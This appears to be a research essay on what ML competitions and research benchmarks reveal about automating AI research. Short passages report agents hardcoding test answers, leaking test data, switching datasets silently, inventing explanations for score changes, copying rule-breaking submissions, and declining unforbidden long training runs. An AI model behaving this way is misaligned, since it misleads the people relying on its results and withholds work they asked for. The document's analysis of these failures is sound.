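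When the top scores in a competition are close together, the best teams have often nearly reached the highest score the data allow. For example, a survey can't reveal everything that determines whether somebody gets vaccinated, so even a perfect method would make some wrong predictions. Downey and Slavitt, in *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 2)*, a post for DrivenData, call this highest score the "aleatoric limit" (aleatoric means due to chance). They estimate it from how the best score so far improves during a contest.

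Their method treats each score as the limit plus an avoidable error. It applies to metrics where lower is better:

score = limit + error, where log(error) follows a normal distribution

The normal distribution is the bell curve. Downey and Slavitt chose this form because the logarithms of the scores in one of DrivenData's practice contests roughly followed such a curve. They go through the submissions in order. If a submission breaks the record, they use its exact score. Otherwise they record only that it was worse than the record, because a terrible submission gives little information about the best possible one. From this they calculate a range of plausible limits. They can narrow the range by combining several of the best models, since a large gain from combining them suggests there is still room to improve.

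An estimate of the limit would improve on DrivenData's "progress to first", which uses the winner's score as its end point. Suppose that, on a metric where lower is better, the benchmark solution scores 0.60, an agent 0.45 and the winner 0.44, and the limit is 0.40. The agent has covered 94% of the distance to the winner but only 75% of the distance to the limit, so a better agent could still beat the winner. If the limit were 0.44, no agent could beat the winner, and we would learn almost nothing about the agent's progress from its future scores.

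The method also helps with contests where every score looks bad. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, the gold cut-off in the contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer is only about a tenth of the way from the score of a do-nothing prediction to a perfect score. Most of the remaining gap may come from disagreement between people, which no model could remove.

Downey and Slavitt tested their method on ten contests, using the first 28 days of each to predict the rest. The winning score fell inside the 90% range for the limit in eight contests, and the later course of the record stayed inside its 90% range in seven. Accurate ranges would contain the result in about nine, but ten contests are too few to show that the ranges are wrong. Downey and Slavitt call the results preliminary. In the worst example they show, few submissions came early, the method estimated little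 room for improvement, and the record then fell well below the predicted range.

Comparing the limit with the winning score is also an indirect test, because the winner may not have reached the limit. A plateau can be misleading, as in Downey and Slavitt's own example of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the best accuracy was close to 80% in 2017 and later passed 90%.

MLE-bench's new test sets are often smaller than the originals, which adds some noise to the scores. In the bird-song contest, the new set has about 64 recordings, while Kaggle's had 323. Random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is roughly twice as large in the new set. When leaderboard scores are close together, that error can decide whether a submission earns a medal.

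### Later tools, less time

An agent replaying a 2015 image contest can use nearly all the methods and pretrained models of the following decade, which the original entrants did not have. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and set their complexity labels from the point of view of an engineer today, so a contest that new tools have made easy gets a Low label. The labels help readers interpret a score, but the agent still has to beat only the scores that teams achieved with the older tools.

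Hindsight can also come from written advice. Some agents consult notes on past Kaggle contests, and their developers may filter out the test contest by name. Jin and colleagues point out that this still lets in notes on later editions of the same contest. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, for example, builds on the first, according to its description, and one of its gold-medal solutions reuses code from the first contest's winner. They therefore allow advice only from contests that the test contest could not have influenced.

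The human results are also an uneven baseline. *AgentGA* notes that Kaggle leaderboards mix serious competitors with casual entrants, and that automated tools did part of the work on some entries.

Agents also have several handicaps. They usually get a day, while people often have weeks or months. MLE-bench's rules forbid them to look at other people's solutions, whereas human teams could read one another's code throughout the contest. *CoMind* removes this handicap by giving its agent the discussions and code that competitors posted before the deadline. People can also choose contests that suit them, while an agent has to attempt all 75 in MLE-bench. Only nine people have won medals in that many contests.

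The time limit matters less when an agent leaves much of its time unused. Clark found that top competitors' models often need several days of training, but that agents often refused to start a training run of more than 15 minutes, even with no rule against it. In the contest about children's literacy, Codex made 62 submissions and still had hours left. The 2024 agents made similarly little use of hardware. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o earned medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU and 8.7% with one, a difference well within the margin of error.

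More recent agents can use extra resources, and their developers often provide them. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 76.0% in November 2026 from a single run with 48 hours per contest. In its comparison table, MLEvolve ran on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. Kaggle's free GPU has 16 GB, although many competitors also use their own machines. Hardware once put agents at a disadvantage, but the H200 did not exist when most of the 75 contests took place, so it gives agents another advantage from competing later. *Humanize MLE Agents* has a six-hour limit and uses MLE-bench's standard GPU, the A10.

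### Kompete-bench and the real leaderboards

In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) criticise MLE-bench for comparing scores on its new test sets with human scores on Kaggle's original ones. To check how much this matters, they used old contests that still accept late submissions, which Kaggle scores on the original test data. They ran six combinations of agent and model once each. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of medals in 15 contests.

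| Agent and model | Medals on MLE-bench's test sets | Medals on Kaggle's test data | Contests with a medal on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agents won 18 medals in total on MLE-bench's test sets and nine on Kaggle's. Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates. The agents won more medals on MLE-bench in all six rows, which supports this conclusion, but the difference in each row is only one or two contests. The last column also suggests that chance plays a large part. If MLE-bench's test sets were simply easier, an agent that won a medal on Kaggle's should usually have won one on MLE-bench's too, but this happened for only three of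 the nine Kaggle medals.

Chan and colleagues anticipated this objection in their original paper. Besides checking the sample submissions, they confirmed that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. The second check is more useful, since agents compete for medals near the top of the ranking. But it shows only that a given solution scores about the same on both test sets, and on a crowded leaderboard a small difference in score can move a submission a hundred places. More runs on Kaggle's own test data would show how large the bias is. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* reports that Kaggle has permanently closed at least two contests from the Low set, so such runs are no longer possible for every contest.

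Kulibaba and colleagues propose Kompete-bench as a replacement, which uses Kaggle's real leaderboards for every contest. It has 15 contests from MLE-bench's Low set, which ended between 2014 and 2017, and 11 from 2024 and 2025. In the recent contests, people and agents had almost the same tools. The main measure is the percentage of human entrants an agent beats, and an invalid submission counts as zero.

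The researchers' own agent, KompeteAI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash for six hours, beat 47.6% of entrants in the old contests and 14% in the recent ones. No agent tested won a medal in the recent contests, although KompeteAI had a medal rate of 51.5% on MLE-bench's Low set. These results date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so they are a poor guide to how agents would do now. They are more useful as evidence of how far an agent's standing can fall when it moves to newer contests.

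### Separating hindsight from skill

MLE-bench's results show a similar fall. Chan and colleagues plotted medals against each contest's end date and found that the 2024 models won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Hindsight would produce this pattern, because agents have less of an advantage over recent teams. But Chan and colleagues also say that the later contests are often harder, and Kulibaba and colleagues say the same of the contests they used, which had large prizes and strong competitors. Contamination would produce the pattern too, since models have read less about recent contests. Human teams in the 2024 and 2025 contests may also have had help from AI.

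A forecaster could remove some of these differences by comparing contests from different years that have the same complexity label and a similar number of teams. *ScienceFlow* provides the data for a 2026 agent, since it lists results for each of the 75 contests. The comparison still couldn't separate the effects of hindsight and contamination, because both shrink as contests get more recent. The contests in *TML-Bench* are recent enough to avoid contamination, but its main scores rank models relative to one another and don't show how the models compare with people.

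A cleaner test would run the same agent on the same contest with and without the pretrained models released after the deadline. It would still miss part of the effect of hindsight, because the agent's language model would have been trained on text about methods developed after the contest.

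## Results in live competitions

A live competition avoids most of the problems with replays, because nobody has yet published the test answers or a winning solution. Entrants also have the same deadline, can use the same pretrained models and coding tools, and are scored on the same test data.

Even in a live contest, an agent may remember how people won similar contests. Its developers still choose which contests to enter, and they may give it far more computing power than most teams have. A live contest also happens only once, so the agent's rank includes any luck it had. Chan and colleagues could reduce the effect of luck in MLE-bench by repeating each experiment and averaging the results.

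Published results from live competitions are also fairly rare. ML Contests, a website that tracks machine learning competitions, surveyed the contests of 2025 and reported in 2026 that it had found no publication showing the supposedly Grandmaster-level agents succeeding in live competitions. Agent K's medals, for instance, all came from contests that had already closed.

### CoMind's eight open contests

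The most useful exception is probably *CoMind*, whose researchers entered their agent in eight Kaggle contests that were still open. The Playground contest in the table below was Kaggle's monthly practice contest for September 2025, so the entries date from about then. The agent ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had 24 hours and a single GPU for each contest. People chose the contests and submitted the predictions, but the agent did the work in between.

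As in its replays, the system started from other competitors' public notebooks and forum posts. One part rated this material for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency. Another proposed new approaches, and four coding agents tried them in parallel. A separate evaluator held back some of the training data and hid the answers from the coding agents, so that they could not fit their models to that data.

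The last column of the table shows the medal that each rank would earn under Kaggle's thresholds, whether or not the contest awarded medals.

| Contest | Rank | Teams | Top | Medal by Kaggle's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
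| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |

On average, CoMind placed ahead of 92.6% of competitors. It placed in the top 5% on three leaderboards and in the top 1% on one of those.

All eight ranks are good enough for a medal, yet the same agent with the same model earned medals in only 36% of MLE-bench's contests. This is surprising because live rivals have modern tools and the agent can't have seen the solutions. The most likely explanation is that the live ranks are not final. Teams keep joining and improving until the deadline, and third place among 51 teams looks like a position from early in a contest. The ranks also come from the public part of the test data. The choice of contests may have helped too, since MLE-bench includes many hard contests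 that an agent's developers might not pick. The 92.6% is therefore good evidence that CoMind could produce competitive entries in a day, though only weak evidence of where it would have finished.

CoMind's use of public notebooks makes its rank harder to interpret. It beat the best public notebook in five of the eight contests. In the other three, anyone who submitted that notebook unchanged would have ranked at least as high. The margin over the best public notebook is therefore a better measure of what the agent added than its rank. In a separate test on 20 of MLE-bench's easier contests, CoMind did much worse and made more invalid submissions without access to public material.

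Impostor Hunt was one of the three contests where CoMind fell short. Competitors had to identify the fake text in each pair, and the dataset was so small that the evaluator could set aside only ten examples. CoMind got all ten right within seven hours, so it could no longer measure whether a change helped. It also had trouble finding good notebooks to learn from, because many of the most popular ones just combined the outputs of stronger solutions.

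### Who made the decisions

People who direct agents themselves have achieved excellent final results. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes a first-place finish in the March 2026 Playground contest, where the task was to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, or about 27 a day. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models in four levels, with later levels trained on the predictions of earlier ones.

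A person set the overall plan and had the agents follow a "playbook" that Kaggle Grandmasters had developed for tabular data. The agents explored the data, built simple models, improved the input features and then combined the models. Both the person and the agents came up with ideas for individual experiments. The agents' main contribution seems to have been the number of experiments they ran, which is especially valuable in a contest where a combination of many different models usually beats any one of them.

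A contest on translating 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets, which ended the same month, required more judgement about the data. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, a competitor called darragh describes coming third out of 3,000 with one teammate while Claude Code wrote the programs. Over those weeks darragh sent about 10,600 messages and received 267,000 from the agent, though these totals include some other projects. The human work was deciding which sources to trust, how good the data had to be, when to retrain and what to try next. For example, the contest required particular markers for gaps in the text where tablets were broken. Getting the markers right raised the score by two points and took the team into the top 20.

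On its own, the agent often chose settings or data that looked reasonable but were wrong. In one case it used a text-matching tool that was 100 times slower than the alternative. By the end of the contest, darragh's standing instructions for the agent had grown to 681 lines, partly to prevent mistakes like these.

Lukyanenko, whose team won silver in the contest on oil and gas wells, had more serious problems with AI agents. Claude repeatedly tried to write fixed answers for the three test wells it could see, although Kaggle replaces those wells with hidden ones for the real scoring. Agents also let test information leak into training, switched datasets without mentioning it and invented explanations for changes in the score. An agent competing without a human would have had to catch these problems itself.

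The CMBAgent system, which had more control over its own work, entered the FAIR Universe challenge at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Entrants had to estimate properties of the universe, and the uncertainty of those estimates, from weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in between. *Competing with AI Scientists* presents the entry as one of the winning solutions in the first phase. The agents built an image-recognition network, trained it on rotated and reflected copies of the lensing maps, and developed a method for estimating the uncertainties.

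The paper's subtitle describes the approach as "fully agent-driven", but its abstract mentions a human in the loop. Human experts added inputs based on the scattering transform, a mathematical summary of the patterns in an image. Comparing the entry's score with and without those inputs would show whether they were a small refinement or made the difference between winning and losing.

Agents wrote most or all of the code in each of these cases, so the table sorts the cases by how much people contributed, from least to most.

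| Case | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *CoMind*, eight Kaggle contests, 2025 | Ahead of 92.6% on average, with the contests still open | Chose the contests and submitted the predictions |
| *Competing with AI Scientists*, FAIR Universe, 2025 | One of the winning entries in the first phase | Gave some guidance and added one kind of input |
| NVIDIA, Playground, March 2026 | 1st | Set the plan and proposed some of the experiments |
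| darragh and a teammate, Akkadian translation, March 2026 | 3rd of 3,000 | Chose the data, the standards and the next step throughout |
| Lukyanenko's team, oil and gas wells, 2026 | 93rd of more than 6,000 | Chose the direction and caught the agents' mistakes |

No agent in these cases won a Kaggle medal without human direction. But the table can't show that agents need direction, because CoMind had a small model from April 2025 and one day per contest, while the directed agents had much stronger models and weeks or months. According to darragh, Kaggle Grandmaster Jean-François Puget wrote about the Akkadian contest that "the era of manual competing is over on Kaggle", but that fully automated competing had probably not begun.

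### Aiden's records in Parameter Golf

In spring 2026 an agent working largely on its own did very well in Parameter Golf, a contest much closer to an AI company's work. OpenAI ran the eight-week challenge partly to find people to hire. Competitors trained small language models for at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions.

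Weco, AIDE's developer, entered an agent called Aiden. It read research papers and other people's submissions, ran its own experiments, and published only results that passed an internal check. Weco's chief executive reports in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026) that Aiden set seven of the 47 official records over about 22 days, and the most successful human set three.

This is a developer's report on its own product, but OpenAI reproduced every record before accepting it. OpenAI's list of nine notable record submissions includes one from "dexhunter", the account Aiden used.

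Aiden was also fairly selective about what it submitted. It ran about 1,300 experiments, or 59 a day, and 28% of its submissions became records. Since it set seven records, it must have made about 25 submissions. Other competitors built on its work. Jiang reports that at least ten of Aiden's submissions each had ten or more citations from other submissions. The equivalent figure for the next contributor, a person, was seven.

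But a count of records treats a tiny improvement the same as a large one, so someone who publishes every small gain immediately will set more records than someone who saves the same gains for one submission.

Jiang traced the ideas behind Aiden's records and found that almost all of them came from people. For one record, Aiden took a technique called gated attention from a research paper on the Qwen models. This improved the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680 but made the model too large for the rules. Aiden then devised a way to compress it, which brought the score back to 1.0718. Aiden also added a better way of splitting text into tokens that another participant had published, and after about five days of further experiments it reached 1.0655. The best comparable result from other competitors was 1.0678.

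Aiden showed skill in noticing that a recent idea could work, solving the problem it created, and persisting with a combination that had so far gained nothing. This work is part of research, and people often abandon it. In one case, Aiden finished an idea that its author had given up on as too hard to implement. But in the contest, Aiden had a large community that kept supplying ideas and a score that could measure an improvement of 0.2%.

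### The moving baseline

Most of Aiden's human rivals were also using agents. OpenAI found that the vast majority of people who submitted to Parameter Golf mentioned agents. A human team's rank in such a contest reflects both its own ability and the help it gets from agents, and that help improves with every new model. An autonomous agent can therefore improve a great deal without rising in the ranking.

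Elo-MMR's formula for the chance of beating an opponent can be used to roughly estimate the size of the effect, if the agent performs at its rating and δ is again 100. Suppose the agent and all the human teams start at 1500, so the agent beats half of them. A year later, a better model has raised the agent to 1700, and a human team using the same model reaches 1750 because its members add some judgement of their own.

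| Human teams using the new model | Share of teams the agent beats |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Half | 63% |
| All | 38% |

The agent has improved by the same amount in every row, but in the last row it ranks lower than it did at the start. A forecaster who looked only at ranks would conclude that the agent had become worse.

Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes entering two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.8, in a public 2026 "speedrun" for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. A day or two before the team planned to publish its results, it found that others had beaten its agents' record. It then started a third run that took the latest human records into account.

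Agents can also raise a competitor's percentile. They make it easier for inexperienced people to enter, and each additional weak team raises the percentile of every team above it. They also encourage copying. OpenAI says that many Parameter Golf submissions were small changes to the leading entries, and that when a submission got an unusually good score by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied it. At times the organisers received hundreds of submissions a day, so they built a bot to flag those that needed human review. When so many entries are near-copies, a slightly better score can overtake dozens that use the same idea.

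Absolute scores avoid part of the problem. Parameter Golf's starting model scored 1.22 bits per byte, and Aiden's 1.0655 would be the same improvement whoever else had entered. This works only within one contest, because a gain in bits per byte can't be compared with a gain in translation quality, for example. To compare contests from different years, developers could enter an old agent alongside the new one each time. The old agent's results would show how much the field had improved, and the gap between the two agents would show how much agents had improved.

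Competitions can also directly measure what humans contribute when they work with AI. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data science contest in October 2025 in which 29 teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards, the researchers ran AI systems on the same problems without human partners and calculated where each would have placed among the teams. Repeating this every year would show whether people using AI still do better than agents working alone. This comparison is arguably more relevant to automation than ranking AI against unaided humans, because a company deciding whether to automate a job already has staff who use AI.

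### Programming contests

Programming contests have a much steadier human baseline. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs that must solve difficult problems within strict limits on time and memory. They have no internet access, so they can't ask a model for help.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), AI systems went from the middle of the field to outscoring every human contestant in two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that a system run by a team at NVIDIA during the 2026 contest scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human and 361.12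 for a gold medal. The organisers did not supervise the run or count it in the official ranking.

The system had the same time and the same 50 submissions per problem as the students, but it could write many more programs. In the standard version of the method, a model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the software submits ten that differ from one another. The model then uses their scores to write the next batch. After five rounds, the system has used all 50 submissions and the model has written up to 1,000 programs. On the 2025 problems, this process raised the score of NVIDIA's larger model from 304 for a single attempt to 502.

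Faster testing may help explain why AI reached first place sooner in programming than in machine learning. A short program takes seconds to test, while Aiden ran only 59 experiments a day on expensive hardware. Programming problems also have exact answers, so the result of a correct solution doesn't depend on noise in the data.

The Japanese company AtCoder runs heuristic contests that resemble machine learning competitions, because nobody knows the perfect answer and entrants try to get the best score they can. An agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI came 21st out of 1,000 in one of these contests in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December it won a four-hour contest against 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300. But Sakana AI also reports that the agent's rating across all its contests put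 it only 66th among active competitors. The rating suggests a much lower level of ability than the win does, and it is the better guide to how the agent would do next time.

According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly won the heuristic division of the 2025 world finals, ahead of 11 other people and an OpenAI model. In 2026 an OpenAI system competed against the human finalists in an exhibition match in the algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300.

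### After first place

Once a system finishes first, its rank can't improve, and ratings don't solve this problem. When a player beats everyone, no finite performance satisfies the basic Elo-MMR equation, because any player, however strong, has some small chance of losing. A rating system has to make an extra assumption to give the winner a finite number, so that number partly reflects the assumption.

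Other details of a contest remain informative. The winning margin at AtCoder was nearly as large as the runner-up's whole score, and the AI solved two problems that no human solved. According to The Decoder, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour in tests on earlier contests, but the fourth problem of the 2026 final took it about three hours and the fifth took longer. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher, said that these two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of the set six months earlier. Although the system came first, some of the problems were near the limit of what it could do.

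Cost can also keep falling after a system reaches first place. If an agent wins a contest for $1,300 one year and $13 the next, the ranking would not show this important progress. A forecaster could also track how much human help a winning system needs, or how large a model it uses. In October 2026, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported the maximum score, 600 out of 600, on that year's IOI problems, so a later system can improve on that result only by being faster or cheaper.

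## What research requires that competitions supply

AI systems have now come first in several kinds of contest, but each time an organiser had already chosen the problem, prepared the materials and decided how to score the answers. Researchers have to do this work themselves. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well AI systems can do it, and how much of AI research depends on it.

### What the organiser does

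The table compares a competitor's position with a researcher's.

| | In a competition | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The organiser states it | The researcher must find one that is worth answering and can be answered |
| Data | The organiser collects, cleans and divides them | The researcher must find or create them, and they may turn out to be useless |
| Measure of success | One fixed metric on hidden data | The researcher must choose what to measure and persuade others that it matters |
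| Deadline | The organiser sets it | The researcher must decide when to stop or give up |
| Proof that a solution exists | The leaderboard shows scores that others have reached | Often there is none |

A team in 200th place knows that a much better model is possible (last row), so it has reason to keep looking. Agents seem to benefit from this knowledge too, since those in Clark's tests soon stopped unless the prompt gave them a target score. A user could invent a target for a research project to keep the agent working, but the target would not help the agent judge whether a failed method needs another week or the idea is wrong.

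Competitions still leave some experimental design to the entrants. In one Kaggle contest, entrants had to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule, and the test set included rules that did not appear in the training data. Jin and colleagues show a solution in which an agent, without being told to check its model this way, trained it on all the rules except one, tested it on the missing rule, and repeated this for each rule.

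### Where competitions sit on CSET's ladder

In their report on the CSET workshop, Toner and colleagues sort the tasks of AI R&D into four levels. Tasks at higher levels require more experience and longer projects, and look harder to automate.

| Rung | Examples | What a Kaggle contest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware engineering | Coding, debugging, managing computing clusters, designing chips | Coding and debugging, usually on one machine |
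| Conducting experiments | Implementing experiments, gathering data, analysing results | Implementation and analysis, with most of the data already gathered |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, identifying what follows from them | Ideas for raising a given score |
| Strategy and leadership | Setting direction, choosing priorities, coordinating the work | How to divide the available time on one problem |

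Competitions therefore cover much of the lower two rungs and only a narrow part of the upper two. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments, and none for ideation or strategy. They warn that data on the upper rungs may be scarce until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggest measuring how long AI systems take to get from engineering to experiments, and from experiments to ideation, as some evidence of when they will reach strategy.

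This method needs a test for each rung, and a Kaggle medal rate can supply dates for only the first one or two. It also assumes that the time between lower rungs helps predict the time between higher ones, which may not be true if the higher rungs are hard for a different reason.

Toner and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about generating ideas. They suggested that a benchmark could test whether AI systems can find ways to lower another model's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Several benchmarks now do something similar.

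### Tests that ask for a new method

Machine learning conferences run competitions on open research problems, which are probably the nearest equivalent to Kaggle contests. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) turned seven of them into tasks for agents, such as merging several language models into one or making a model forget part of its training data. It left out contests that an entrant could win with a standard algorithm or a long search over settings. An agent starts from a working program and may change only the method. Its score is the fraction it closes of the gap between that program and the top human entry, which is the same formula as DrivenData's "progress to first".

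In early 2025, the best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap across seven tasks. This was a low score, especially as Zhang and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts at each task. The average also depended heavily on one task, predicting rainfall from satellite data, where the agent closed 43.1% of the gap. It averaged 3.7% on the other six.

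Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o ideas from research papers and the reports of top teams, and its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%. With ideas from another AI system instead, its average was 7.1%. There were only seven tasks, so these differences may be noise, but they suggest that a lack of good ideas wasn't the only obstacle, because the agents could not reliably carry out good ideas when they had them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are mainly useful as a starting point for a trend.

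*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with published methods instead of human entrants. Its eight tasks cover basic problems such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, in which a model must learn several tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. At least one agent using a model from mid-2025 beat the baseline method on every task. In continual learning, an agent called The AI Scientist raised accuracy from 27% to 78%.

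Zou and colleagues deliberately chose classic baselines with plenty of room for improvement, so an agent could beat them without making a major advance, by using a better method that somebody else had already published. Each agent also had three rounds of up to 100 steps, and its result was the best test-set score from any of them, so luck helped. FML-bench is better suited to comparing agents with one another than with researchers.

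*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder to succeed with an existing method, because its baselines are the strongest published methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. Its 140 tasks span 12 areas of machine learning, and in each task the agent may change one component, such as the optimizer or the training objective. The benchmark fixes shared settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and limits the model's size where an agent could enlarge it. When Lyu and colleagues removed the size limit, some agents got higher scores just by making the model bigger.

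The new method also has to work in at least three settings, for example on different datasets or at different model sizes. For each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings:

task score = (*S*<sub>1</sub> × *S*<sub>2</sub> × … × *S*<sub>K</sub>)<sup>1/*K*</sup>

A method that scores 60 in two settings and 5 in a third gets an overall score of 26, although its ordinary average is 42. An agent therefore can't make up for failing in one setting by doing very well in another. The best human methods average 42.6, slightly below 50, because different methods can be best in different settings.

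Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.9, both below the best human methods on average. But Claude beat the human methods in optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3) and in robotics (45.6 against 41.7). Gemini beat them in deep learning (44.8 against 41.3) and was about level in language models (43.8 against 43.7). Several of these areas are close to the work of an AI company. The agents had only 20 actions and three tests per task, far less experimentation than most published methods require.

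The tasks in *NatureBench* (2026) come from 90 papers in Nature journals, on subjects such as proteins, cells and physical systems. Its developers removed all descriptions of each paper's method, so that agents had to find their own. An agent has four hours, usually with one GPU, and can check its score on the hidden test while it works. The score is the relative gap between the agent's result *m* and the published result *m*<sub>pub</sub>:

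*g* = (*m* − *m*<sub>pub</sub>) / |*m*<sub>pub</sub>|

The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. The developers count *g* above 0.1 as clearly surpassing the paper, so if a paper reports an accuracy of 0.80, the agent needs more than 0.88.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best first results. It clearly surpassed 17.8% of the papers and at least matched 47.8%. The second figure is probably the better guide, since some papers can't be clearly surpassed. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.95, even a perfect model has a *g* of only 0.05. Claude's median gap was −0.007, so on a typical task it came within 1% of the published result.

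Ten agents succeeded most often by turning the scientific problem into a familiar prediction problem, the approach behind 45.5% of their valid successes. This is the skill that Kaggle contests exercise most. Among the failures, 45.1% came from choosing the wrong method and 24.4% from too little computing time.

Better ideas might not have prevented all of the failures. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the original papers and told to reproduce their methods, it came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on only 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it had matched or beaten the published result on 33. The four-hour limit and the agent's mistakes must therefore explain many of the low scores.

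### The same models on both kinds of test

Some models have both a medal rate and a research score. The medal rates in the table are for MLE-bench.

| Model | Medal rate | Research score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% on 30 contests | Beat the published result on 21.7% of 40 NatureBench tasks |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% on the 22 low-complexity contests | Beat the published result on 26.7% of 40 NatureBench tasks |
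| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% on all 75 contests | Clearly surpassed 4.4% of 90 NatureBench tasks, at least matched 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% on all 75 contests | 34.9 on MLS-Bench, against 42.6 for the best human methods |

The GLM-5.2 row is the best controlled because Brilliantov and colleagues obtained both figures with the same simple agent, Malena, and the same type of GPU. The other rows combine results from different groups, agents and time limits.

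The table makes research look harder than it is, because a medal requires only a place in roughly the top 10% to 40%, while beating the best published result is more like coming first. A fairer comparison would count how often the agent beat the winning team in each contest. But Brilliantov and colleagues scored research more generously, using each agent's best submission according to the hidden test, while the medal rate depends on the submission the agent chose.

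DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest medal rate in the table and the lowest score on NatureBench. Its 80.0% medal rate comes from *Praxist*, which selected the best valid result from a very large number of attempts, whereas its NatureBench score comes from a single four-hour run per task. A medal rate obtained with that much search is a poor guide to how well a model will do on research tasks with limited time and few attempts.

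New models are improving at research tasks as well as Kaggle contests, despite the differences between the two. *NatureBench* includes two versions of models from four companies, and in each case the newer version clearly surpassed more papers. The share rose from 12.2% to 17.8% for Claude, 8.9% to 14.4% for GPT, 7.8% to 15.6% for GLM and 1.1% to 11.1% for MiniMax.

### New ideas and useful ideas

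An agent might fall short in research because it has too few new ideas or because its new ideas are no good. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (August 2026), Bhushan, Zhang and Wang tried to distinguish these two causes by comparing agents' solutions with those of people on Kaggle.

They used ten contests from MLE-bench and ran the AIDE scaffold eight times on each with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Each run lasted up to eight hours and produced up to ten working solutions. Bhushan and colleagues measured three things:

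- **P-creativity** (psychological creativity) is how much a solution differs from the agent's own earlier solutions in the same run.
- **H-creativity** (historical creativity) is how much it differs from the human solutions to the same contest.
- **Impact** is how far it moves from the score of Kaggle's sample submission towards the winning score.

H-creativity was measured by comparing each of the agent's solutions with 877 to 3,747 public notebooks for the contest. Software found the human solutions with the most similar descriptions, and GPT-5 then rated the agent's solution against them from 0 to 4.

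GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for notebooks that reached gold-medal level, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.84, not significantly different from gold. Solutions to entirely different contests, rated as a control, averaged 2.39, so GPT-5's solutions were unusual but still relevant to the problem. However, only 17 of its 80 runs (21.25%) reached medal level.

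Among the human medallists, solutions that won better medals tended to be more novel. In the agents' runs, changes in novelty from one solution to the next had almost no correlation with changes in score. In 87% of 92 cases where a very novel solution scored badly, the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median improvement was zero. In one run on cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 found an unusual approach by its fourth solution and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

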